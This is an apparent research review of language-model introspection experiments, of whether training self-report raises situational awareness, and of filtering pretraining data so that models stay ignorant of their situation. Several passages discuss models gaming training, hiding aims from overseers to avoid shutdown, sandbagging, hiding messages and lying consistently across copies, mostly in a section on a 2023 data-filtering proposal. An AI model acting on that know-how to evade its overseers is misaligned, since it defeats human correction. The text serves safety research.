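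Macar and colleagues intervened more directly on the tendency to deny. Researchers can find a pattern in a network's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse. Removing it from Gemma3-27B raised detection of injected thoughts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both detected the thought and named it correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Much of the ability must already have been there, because removing the pattern gives the model no information about itself.

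They also trained five models to prefer answers affirming that they have internal states over answers denying it. One set of preferred answers said the model doesn't feel things as humans do but something in it plays the same role. That training improved detection of injected thoughts in all five models, with few additional false positives. Training the models to sound emotional mostly made them claim injected thoughts that weren't there, and training them to sound tentative had no effect.

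If a model's poor reports are partly due to reluctance, learning what it is could make them worse. In the answers that Macar and colleagues trained the models to avoid, the model typically began by saying that it was a language model and so had no feelings or thoughts. A model that had never learned this would have one less reason to deny an internal state. But it might also have less reason for caution, as the base models' many false positives suggest, so its developers would still have to teach it not to claim states it didn't have.

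Research on the networks' inner workings also separates deciding whether to report an injected thought from knowing what the thought is. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found "gate" features that promote the answer "no" unless other features, which respond to injections, suppress them. When they set the most important gates back to the levels seen without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so that it only had to name the thought, the same change lowered correct answers much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

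*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a similar division in smaller models from three families. One group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, affected whether a model reported a change, and another helped select the position it named. When the researchers reset the first group to the state it had without an injection, the models often answered "none", even though the second group still carried the position.

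In a related account, Fornasiere and colleagues say that preference training made OLMo more reluctant to report that a sentence had been disturbed when it was unsure, but no less sensitive to the disturbance. This helps explain why base models can do badly when asked whether anything happened but well when asked where, since the second question already assumes that something did.

However, a model cannot always use the information in its network. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether anything had changed. Across more than 78,000 measurements, no model answered better than chance. Yet in two of the models, a classifier reading the same activations recognised the interventions with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated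 lower confidence in that answer after an intervention.

The classifier had training that the models lacked, so its success doesn't prove that the models had access they weren't using. Small changes that enable the model itself to report correctly are better evidence. Ferrara fine-tuned one model to report such interventions, and it correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones, with directions it hadn't seen in training. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations in every trial, which raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without adding false positives. Either kind of training might have created some access rather than revealed it, though Macar and colleagues found that the model relied on much the same parts of the network as before. Neither method required teaching the model who had built it or how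 it was deployed.

### Noticing something without knowing what it is

The models in these experiments may be noticing very little about themselves. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If Qwen had some sense of the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

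Other tests suggest that detection and naming are separate. When the researchers made the model say the injected word at the start of the conversation, naming improved more than detection at every layer. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Correct names also tended to appear later in an answer than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, and that they guess correctly because the injection pushes them to talk about that concept.

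Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have a partial answer. They removed the vector before asking and had the model pick a number from a shuffled list, so a mere tendency to say "bread" would not have produced the right answer. Each of their 24 prompts yielded at least 0.52 bits of information about the concept. But they accept that traces of an injection could persist and influence an answer without the model recognising them as its own state.

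Lederman and Mahowald told their models in the prompt what they were and what the researcher could do to them. The models still said "apple" instead of naming the concept, so their failure was not due to ignorance of the experiment.

In a further control, which tests something close to self-location, Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen whether the researcher had injected a thought into *another* model. For injections at many layers, it answered yes as often as when asked about itself, which suggests that the injection was only making it agree with this kind of question. At other layers, it answered yes more often about itself. Even there, at one setting, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though both rates were lower than for the question about whether a thought had been injected into Qwen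 itself.

The tendency to say yes is a bigger problem in small models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) compared the usual question with ones such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. They concluded that stronger injections made small models more inclined to agree, not better at introspection. This can't be the whole explanation in Gemma3-27B. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and moved its activations from one concept toward the other, in both directions. For 23.3% of the pairs, both directions triggered detection. If a single direction in the network made the model say "yes", the opposite direction should have made it say "no".

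### Whether an unusual state is enough

Singh and colleagues argue that the models may be responding to anything unusual, including unusual text. In an ordinary injection experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "something is odd here" are true in exactly the same trials. The researchers therefore added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its activations unchanged.

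Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the ordinary test, with few false positives. When they could choose only between an injected thought and no intervention, they often labelled the gaslight trials as injections. When they could also choose manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues claim that success in the ordinary test doesn't show that a model monitors its own states. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large would also pass. They don't conclude that these models can't introspect, and they expect that training could teach a model to distinguish injections from manipulation through the text.

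Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that text also changes a model's internal states, so a model that confuses the two cases may have access to its state and be wrong only about the source. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* rejects the choice between detecting anomalies and introspecting, and counts noticing an internally caused change as introspection if the report meets Lindsey's definition.

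The first reply matters more for separability. Where a state came from, whether a sentence in the prompt or a researcher's vector, is a fact about the model's circumstances, not about the state. A person can notice that they feel dizzy without knowing whether the heat or something in their drink caused it, and we wouldn't say they had failed to introspect. To pass the three-way test, a model has to recognise its state and also know something about what can be done to a neural network. A model without this situational knowledge would probably fail, even if it could report the state itself well.

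Fornasiere and colleagues' second experiment separates these two requirements better. They disturbed a sentence with either dropout or noise and asked models which they had used. Without examples, only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, grew more accurate as the disturbance got stronger. Most of the others could learn the distinction from labelled examples in the prompt. These models could evidently already detect a difference between the two states, and learned from the examples what to call each one.

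## Whether training a model to introspect makes it more situationally aware

A developer might want a model that reports candidly on itself but knows little about its situation. But training the model to introspect might also teach it what it is and when someone is testing it. Two studies looked for this side effect by training models to report on themselves and then testing them on the Situational Awareness Dataset. The overall score hardly changed in either study, though scores on some parts of the benchmark did.

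### Models that predict their own answers

*Looking Inward* describes the earlier experiment, from October 2024. The researchers gave a model a prompt such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they quoted the prompt and asked what the second character of the model's answer would be. If the answer was Togo, the correct reply was "o". Other questions asked whether the answer would be an even number, or whether the model would pick the option that made more money. The model had to reply at once, so it couldn't write out its answer and then inspect it.

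They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples about its own behaviour and tested it on datasets they had kept out of this training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 70B's rose from 26.4% to 48.5%. To find out whether the models were using information that an outsider lacked, the researchers also trained each model on the same facts about the other:

| Model whose answers they had to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
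|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama 70B levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The self-predictions also seem to have been partly grounded in the model's actual behavior. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these examples asked the model about itself. The training also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts, and where they had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

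### One related task improved

The researchers then gave GPT-4o the Situational Awareness Dataset. For comparison, they tested a control version, which they had fine-tuned on similar tasks with worked examples so that it could learn them without introspecting:

| Version of GPT-4o | Whole benchmark | Predict Tokens task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Trained to predict itself | 0.48 | 0.41 |

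Predict Tokens closely resembles the training, and the researchers saw no consistent improvement on the other tasks. The overall score includes Predict Tokens, so the rest of the benchmark must have improved less than the total did, if at all. The training also brought no clear gains in coordinating with copies of the same model, deliberately underperforming on tests, or hiding messages in text.

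*Looking Inward* warns that introspection could increase situational awareness, since a model might use its self-knowledge to infer how people evaluate it. Two copies of a model might also tell consistent lies if each could predict what the other would say.

The benchmark result is only weak evidence against this warning, because the models had learned very little that could serve as a clue. Knowing that it would answer "Togo" doesn't help GPT-4o identify itself unless it also knows how other models would answer.

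Even after training, the models' broader self-knowledge was poor. They failed to predict the length of their answers or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They could learn to predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but no better than another model could. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour here with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

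### Models that report which part of the network they used

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report internal states that never appear in their text. Proprioception is the sense by which people know the position of their limbs. Geiping prefers this word to "introspection" because the states exist whether or not the model reports them, and because researchers can check every answer.

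The main example concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a set of subnetworks, or experts. A router in each of these layers picks a few experts to process each token. The model Geiping studied most closely, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has about 8 billion parameters and 32 experts per routed layer. In a typical question, the model had to name the expert that layer 17's router had ranked highest for the word "cat" in an earlier message. A random guess would be right 3.1% of the time.

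Training a model on such questions is difficult because every update to the network can change the right answers. Suppose a researcher records that layer 17 sends "cat" to expert 9, then trains the model on that label a thousand steps later, when the layer sends "cat" to expert 21 instead. The model can reduce its error only by learning that 9 is a likely answer for "cat", so the training would reward it for ignoring its own state.

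Geiping therefore stored no labels. Each label came from the live forward pass, meaning the same run of text through the network on which the training calculated the model's error. The part of the error that taught the model to name the right expert was

−w log P(e),

where e is the expert that the router has just ranked highest and P(e) is the probability the model gives to e as its answer. The weight w was normally 1. Geiping lowered it to 0.1 when e was already the most common answer for that word and layer, so the model gained little by memorising common answers.

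*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that simple supervised training on self-reports can lead to causal bypass, in which the self-reports are accurate but not grounded.

After training, LFM named the right expert 62.8% of the time. A table of the most common answers would have scored 19.0%, and the model scored 44.7% on the questions that table got wrong. Training also changed many of the routing decisions, and in those cases the model mostly reported the current expert rather than the old one. This suggests that its reports were grounded in its current routing.

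The model never learned to report what share of the routing weight the leading expert had received. When two experts were so nearly tied that tiny numerical differences decided between them, it could name one of the two but couldn't identify which one the router had picked.

### What happened to the model's other self-knowledge

Geiping trained other versions of LFM on different internal states, including the model's predictions for the next token, and one version on all 12 kinds of question. These are some of the results:

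| Measure | Before training | Routing | Next-token predictions | All 12 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness score | 42.4 | 41.5 | 40.8 | 41.2 |
| Accuracy at predicting its own answers | 41.3 | 39.6 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Calibration error on trivia (lower is better) | 19.9 | 23.0 | 18.1 | 19.7 |
| Injected thoughts detected | 0.0 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 11.5 |
| Injected thoughts claimed when there were none | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.9 | 8.0 |

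None of these versions scored higher on situational awareness than the original. The routing version's score fell to 39.5 after the first stage of training and recovered most of the loss in the second.

The routing version scored lower overall, but it did slightly better on the benchmark's introspection questions, which concern hypothetical sentences, and on recognising evaluations. It also made fewer claims that only a human could truthfully make, such as being able to scratch someone's head.

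The rise in evaluation awareness would matter most to a developer, but it was small, and Geiping says only that the models are "potentially more aware". Introspection may not have caused the rise. The training questions repeatedly referred to the model's layers, router and experts. Training on thousands of such questions could well lead a model to stop talking as if it had a body, whether or not it has learned to sense its own routing.

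Learning one kind of self-knowledge did little to improve the others. The version that could name its experts was no better at predicting its own answers, and its calibration was slightly worse. The next-token version's training included questions about entropy, a measure of how undecided the model was about the next token. It answered 53.8% of these correctly, compared with 21.8% for a table of common answers. Yet its calibration error on trivia questions fell only from 19.9 to 18.1, and its confidence became slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It also began to report injected thoughts, but more often when there were none.

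### How far other training spreads

Other experiments also suggest that self-knowledge spreads unevenly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained small models to say whether they knew the answers to trivia questions. They measured how well a model's "yes" and "no" separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 is moderately good. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.94 of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. Training on English questions also improved this ability on other datasets, in other languages and on invented facts that the researchers had just taught the models. The transfer was wide, but all of it concerned the single ability to tell whether one knows an answer.

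*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* provides less convincing evidence of transfer. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to locate an altered sentence raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%, where guessing would give 10%. On a second task, saying which of two sentences had the stronger alteration, the model's best average after training was 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, though it reached 100% at the most favourable settings. The researchers call this generalization because the model had averaged 30.2% before training. They also tested for side effects on general knowledge and common sense, but those tests can't show whether situational awareness changed.

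In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined behaviour that matters more in practice, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, or lying under pressure. They asked 12 models how often they would behave in these ways under various conditions, then compared the predictions with what the models did. The correlation averaged 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but reached 0.28 when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the models themselves. Frontier models were no better than smaller ones at identifying which tendencies were their own.

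Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour, but the gains didn't spread widely to other behaviours. The training also changed the behaviour, so the model partly described how it used to behave. Geiping avoided this problem by reading labels from the live forward pass.

These results also suggest how a study could find a false link between introspection and situational awareness. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models answer questions about themselves mainly from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. If so, a model that learned more about AI assistants could appear to improve at both, even if its access to its own states hadn't changed. A test of introspection would have to rule this out by asking the model the same questions about other models.

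### What the situational awareness score measures

Training a model to introspect could raise its score on the Situational Awareness Dataset without making it more aware of its situation, because the dataset combines introspective and situational questions in a single score. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) lists the dataset's tasks as reporting facts about oneself, recognising one's own text, identifying the deployment context and following instructions that depend on self-knowledge. *AwarenessBench* borrows several of these tasks, but it classes questions about whether a model needs three meals a day and whether it can recognise its own writing as self-awareness, and only those about what stage the model is in, such as whether its answer will probably feed into an evaluation of its capabilities, as situational awareness.

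The wording of the questions also affects accuracy. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded the benchmark's questions about developer oversight, using neutral paraphrases chosen by a language model. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 percentage points, with a significant drop in 13 of 36 models. Geiping's routing version lost 0.9 points on the whole benchmark. The two figures come from different models and sets of questions, but the comparison is a reason not to read much into a change of about a point in either direction.

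The same study compared several measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models, including how well a model recognised an evaluation and how much its behaviour changed when a prompt implied it was being evaluated. Only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant. Situational awareness may therefore be several abilities, and introspection training could affect one of them without changing situational awareness overall.

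### Whether the two abilities rise together across models

If introspection led to situational awareness, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other. But the same correlation could appear simply because more capable models do better at most things. In Lindsey's tests, the most capable models were also the best at introspection. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

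An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose introspection (I) and situational awareness (S) each have a correlation of 0.7 with general ability (G). Even with no other link between them, they would have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other. Researchers can correct for this by calculating the partial correlation,

(r_IS − r_IG r_SG) / √((1 − r_IG²)(1 − r_SG²)),

where r_IS is the correlation between I and S, and so on. If the observed correlation between introspection and situational awareness were 0.6, the formula would reduce it to about 0.22. Nobody appears to have published this calculation for the two abilities.

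Post-training could be another common cause. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions, improved models' recognition of evaluations more than a tenfold increase in size did. In the experiments with OLMo and Gemma, post-training also enabled models to tell real injected thoughts from imagined ones. The two abilities could therefore appear at about the same time without either causing the other.

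*AwarenessBench*, which covers 18 models and 15 abilities, is the closest thing to a suitable dataset. Models with higher overall scores do better on most of the abilities but tend to do worse on two. One is listing exactly which facts they used to solve a problem, which is close to reporting their own reasoning. The other is giving the same answer every time to questions such as what their favourite flower is. So at least one kind of self-report doesn't improve with the overall score. But that score is a weak measure of situational awareness in the sense that matters here, because the benchmark's situational awareness category consists mostly of planning, causal reasoning and recognising misuse.

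### What the training experiments leave open

GPT-4o and LFM already had situational knowledge from ordinary pretraining and post-training, so neither training experiment shows what introspection training would do to a model that had never read about AI. This makes the results more reassuring in one respect, because the models' scores didn't rise even though they probably had much of the background knowledge needed to draw conclusions about their circumstances. But the training gave them little new to draw conclusions from, since it didn't teach them self-knowledge that would be a useful clue, such as where their knowledge of events ends.

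Geiping's method also couldn't produce a model that introspects but lacks situational facts, because its questions name parts of the model's architecture. The questions in *Looking Inward* avoid this, since a model can predict the second character of its answer without knowing that it has layers. *Me, Myself, and π* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 ordinary questions with randomly chosen words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although its fine-tuning had included no questions about itself.

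A more informative experiment would train a model to report things that differ between models and that people write about, such as its knowledge cutoff or the mistakes it tends to make. The researchers would ask about these in everyday words, let the model reason at length, and score the introspective and situational tasks separately. They would also need a version of the model that had never learned the situational facts. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether introspection had led the model to new facts or only made it more likely to mention what it already knew.

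## What would have to be left out of the training data

To find out whether introspection depends on situational facts, researchers would need a model that never learned those facts. The most direct way to make one is to remove the text that teaches them from the pretraining data. AI safety researchers have discussed this since 2023, mainly as a defence against deceptive models.

### Deleting research on AI

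A proposal from that year begins by listing what a model would need to know to game its training: that it is a model in training, roughly how training changes it, and what its overseers reward and watch for. It would also need to expect people to supervise it less closely later. To hide bad aims for long, it would have to know that people would shut it down if they discovered those aims, and how the tools for reading its internal states work. A model could work out most of this from the internet, but probably not from text unrelated to AI.

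The proposed remedy is to remove machine learning papers and the main online forums about AI safety, which might contain about 80% of the dangerous material, though that figure is a guess. Since these texts are a tiny share of all training data, removing them should reduce general ability only slightly.

In one experiment, removing most discussion of AI from the training data barely lowered general ability. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without that material. For the filtered model, they used a list of blocked terms to flag 9.30% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 7.88% in a shorter second stage, and replaced these with repeats of other documents. After identical post-training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven tests of general ability, and the unfiltered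 one averaged 0.49. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of how well a model understands the letters in words. But the researchers deliberately kept basic knowledge of AI in the data, and models of this size are too weak to show what a model used as a research assistant would lose from filtering.

Another objection to the proposal is that developers would lose such an assistant, and many safety researchers hope that AI models will help with their work. Developers could test the filtered model first and fine-tune it on the missing research only if it passes. But fine-tuning would give the model information it lacked during testing, so the test results might no longer apply.

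Deleting whole websites also removes a lot of harmless text. A language model could instead search the data for narrow topics, such as how developers plan to test models for deception. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) similarly suggest removing papers that describe effective ways for an AI to misbehave, along with documents that encourage misbehavior.

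No filter would catch everything, and a capable model might reconstruct some of what is missing. If the aim is only to make cheating harder, an easy measure can be worth taking even if it works only partly. The gaps matter more if the aim is to separate introspective self-knowledge from situational awareness, because a model that has never read about deception tests may still know that it is an AI, which company made it and that companies test their products.

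### What a fuller separation would remove

A model with low situational awareness would have to miss much more than research. It could learn from an ordinary newspaper that companies train chatbots and test them before release. These kinds of text would all have to go:

| Text | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Papers, textbooks and code about machine learning | How models learn, what parts they have and how developers test them |
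| News, company announcements and forum posts about AI | Which systems exist, who makes them and how people use them |
| Fiction about AI | How people expect an artificial mind to behave |
| Transcripts of assistants, and other text that assistants wrote | How an AI talks about itself and what it says it can't do |
| Post-training examples about identity | Its own name and maker |
| Post-training examples of using software tools | That it works through programs on tasks people set |

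Fiction seems to affect how a model represents itself. *Scaling Monosemanticity* examined features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which are patterns in the network's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. When a user asked the model how it felt, one of the active features represented AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. The paper concludes that the model's picture of its assistant character draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily humanlike. When the researchers strongly suppressed another feature, which represented dialogue and assistants, the model dropped the assistant character and answered more like a person.

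The examples about identity are the easiest to remove, since Tülu 3 learned its name and maker from only a couple of hundred prompts. But removing only these would achieve little. A model trained on thousands of conversations with assistants could still recognise that it was acting as one, even without its name in the data. The rewards in post-training could also teach it something about its situation, whatever text the developers had removed.

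The filter must leave in ordinary writing about human minds, including psychology, because a model would need its vocabulary to report on itself. People write constantly about believing, doubting, guessing, forgetting and having reasons, and a model could learn from them how "I think it's ten" differs from "I know it's ten". A simple list of blocked terms may work poorly, because "neural network", "training", "memory" and "attention" are also common in writing about people and animals. An overly strict filter could damage introspection by removing the vocabulary for describing minds, and researchers might then wrongly attribute the damage to the loss of situational facts.

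### How well filtering works on hazardous biology

The best evidence on filtering comes from attempts to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. One version of the filter deleted every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for the final stage.

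Another version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests. They did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology that they had to answer without seeing a list of options. Even when fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, they resisted learning it more than ten times as well as models protected only in post-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring back any of the knowledge.

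This resistance may not carry over to situational facts, because filtering is better suited to removing a large body of expertise than to hiding a few facts. The biology tests covered hundreds of technical details, whereas a developer or user can tell a model in one sentence that it is a language model and that somebody is testing it. A model that had never heard of language models might not understand the sentence, but a few pages of explanation would probably be enough.

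O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering the training data didn't stop models from using information in their prompts. They wrote 1,000 questions that an expert could answer from memory and anyone could answer after reading a particular research abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a network's processing of harmful text, made models much worse at using the abstract. But no defence withstood both fine-tuning on the missing material and a prompt containing the answer.

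If a model trained on filtered data can use a fact as soon as it reads it, filtering can keep introspective self-knowledge separate from situational awareness during training but not during use. Circuit breaking might help maintain the separation during use, but a model that couldn't process sentences about AI would respond strangely in conversation, and its overseers couldn't ask it about AI.

Developers could also give the model false information about the subject. The proposal from 2023 mentions this as a fallback, and O'Brien and colleagues tried it on biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive papers with errors, subtle in one set and glaring in another, and added the results to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the sensitive questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the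 models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. False stories about AI could similarly introduce a model to the idea its developers wanted to hide.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents, but when they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than an unfiltered one. Deciding which documents reveal an AI's situation is a vaguer task, so a filter for them that does well in tests seems at least as likely to fail on real data.

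### Filtering a few words at a time

Models can learn about a sensitive subject from documents that mention it only in passing. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this as a reason to filter individual tokens rather than whole documents.

Researchers tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping closely related biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models were too small to learn those subjects well. In one method, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. The other method also replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

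To compare methods, Rathi and Radford calculated how much filtering slowed the model's learning:

slowdown = C / C₀.

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models (1.8 billion parameters), replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. Both figures grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and their free-response answers to medical questions were correct about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model's. Their performance on other subjects hardly changed.

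This is encouraging, because frontier models are far larger and filtering should slow them even more. But a slowed model may still learn something about the missing subject. If the slowdown stayed at a factor of 7,000, a filtered model trained with 10²⁵ operations would predict text on that subject about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1.4 × 10²¹. The unfiltered model would be weak by current standards, but it might well know what a computer program is and that some programs can talk.

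One advantage of token filtering is that it could replace a single sentence about chatbots in a long article about the economy and keep the rest. But a model that kept seeing placeholders where companies announced new products, or where students got help with their essays, might learn a good deal about what was missing.

### Why AI is a harder subject to remove

The blocked terms in the AI and biology experiments flagged similar shares of the training data, so the amount of text about AI does not by itself explain why it is harder to remove. One difference is that recent text on almost any subject can mention AI, while detailed instructions for handling a dangerous virus appear mostly in technical writing. AI assistants have also written some of the text that developers now train on, and their phrasing can reveal that an AI wrote it, even when the text is about cooking, for example.

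Filtering for situational awareness also differs from filtering biology in what counts as success. A biology filter can let through the fact that viruses cause disease, because this doesn't help anyone make a weapon. For situational awareness, the basic facts matter most, because a model that has learned only that companies train programs on text and test them could begin to consider whether it is one of those programs.

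A model is hardest to keep ignorant of its situation when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks with software and the web. The instructions for its tools may describe them as tools for AI agents. A programmer may ask it to fix an application that sends questions to a language model. Websites require visitors to prove that they aren't robots, and a search for almost any recent news will turn up an article about AI. Developers could filter these pages too, but an agent that couldn't read much of the web would be far less useful. A model that answered questions about chemistry in short, isolated conversations would be much easier to keep ignorant.

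### Models that have read little or nothing about AI

Researchers have already trained models that lack much of this text, though usually for other reasons. Some want to study the past without modern assumptions, or to test whether a model can forecast events it can't have read about. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish from before 1918, surveys several such projects. These are some of the models that predate modern computing:

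| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest date of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | Before 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | From 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |

A historical cutoff is simpler than a list of blocked words, but later text still gets in. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that their model can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A smaller version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and laws he signed after 1930. Such leaks come from books catalogued with the wrong date, or old texts with modern introductions. The researchers also avoided transcribing scanned pages with modern AI systems, which sometimes insert modern facts.

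Turning a historical model into an assistant creates further problems. Levine and colleagues couldn't use ordinary post-training data, because it would have taught talkie how a modern chatbot behaves. They started with questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After the judging stage, the smaller version wrote in numbered lists, like a magazine website. Training on a modern assistant's judgments can evidently transfer that assistant's habits, and might transfer hints about the model's situation in the same way.

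In a user-posted transcript titled *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, the model describes itself as an unmarried man, born in Virginia in 1856 and educated at Princeton. This is only an anecdote, and the question invited a human answer, but it is consistent with the human diary entries that the small OLMo 2 model wrote.

Nobody appears to have tested the calibration or introspection of any of these models. The published tests mostly measure what the models know. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), for example, reports that historical models assign lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoff, whereas a modern model's probabilities stay fairly flat across the years. This shows that the cutoff worked, but not whether the models can report where their knowledge ends.

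### The nearest test so far

The closest example is a 318-million-parameter model trained on Classical Chinese, described in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026). Its training data consisted of 1.56 billion tokens of histories, poems, medical books and religious texts, with no English letters or Arabic numerals. When asked what artificial intelligence is, the model produced a Buddhist-style passage about wisdom and karma.

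The researchers gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events, 92 of invented events, and 92 in which a real figure did something fictional, such as a poet presenting the emperor with the art of flying. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text more surprising. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where each P is the probability the model gave to the next token. The averages were 31.3 for real events, 74.7 for invented ones and 132.8 for the mixtures. The model therefore had information that could help to separate fact from fiction.

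The model didn't put this information into words. Phrases such as "I have not heard" appeared in 8.3% of its answers to familiar kinds of question, but in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Officials in the training text often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a confident answer, and the model seems to have copied this habit. The difference is only suggestive, because it comes from seven stages of a single training run.

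This model seems to lack both situational facts and the ability to report its own doubt, but the first probably didn't cause the second. Chen, Lian and colleagues ran similar tests on four versions of GPT-2 and three Japanese models, all trained on much more modern text, and none expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions than about familiar ones. None of the eight models had gone through post-training. The researchers conclude that a model needs explicit training to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer.

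That conclusion may be too strong. It is based on counts of spontaneous expressions of doubt from models with under 1.6 billion parameters. Much larger pretrained models were fairly well calibrated when Kadavath and colleagues gave them examples and asked directly. High perplexity also isn't quite the same as doubt, since unusual wording can make a true sentence surprising.

According to the study, text that expresses doubt must stay in the training data, but it isn't enough if writers express doubt mainly to be polite. A model would learn more from text in which people say they are unsure when they really are, such as scientific arguments or diaries, or from post-training examples that link words of doubt to the model's own errors.

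### The missing experiment

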